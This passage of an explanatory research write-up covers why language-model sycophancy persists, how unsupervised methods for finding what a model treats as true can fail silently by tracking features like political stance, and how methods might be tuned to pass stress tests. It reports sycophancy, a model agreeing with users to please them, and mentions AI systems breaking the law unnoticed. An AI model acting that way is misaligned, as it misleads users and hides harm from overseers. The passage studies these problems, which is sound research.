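Africa and Mani think that sycophancy persists because agreeing with the user is a consistent strategy. Fine-tuning the models on their own ordinary answers, without selecting for consistency, did not increase sycophancy on average. But the models were already sycophantic by design, so the result is weaker evidence about other models. The increase from selecting for consistency was also large in pretrained Llama models but close to zero in the instruction-tuned versions.

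### Silent failure

In all these experiments, researchers could tell from correct labels that a method had failed. Someone using an unsupervised method has no such labels for the questions that matter. Canavan and colleagues give the example of searching for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method sorted the cases by a feature other than truth, its results could still look right, and the failure could stay hidden until it had catastrophic consequences.

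A method can do well on GSM8K and still follow political stance on LIAR, so testing it on GSM8K beforehand would not remove this risk. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing on data that have the same difficulties as the intended use. They add that success on their own data sets would not be enough either, because a real task could pose a difficulty nobody has anticipated.

Once such tests exist, researchers can also tune methods to pass them. A reader of the post by Shrivastava and colleagues worried that developers would add a few thousand examples of each known problem and stop there. According to the reply, a method would be promising if it solved about 90% of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by others, without appearing to exploit differences between the tests and real use.
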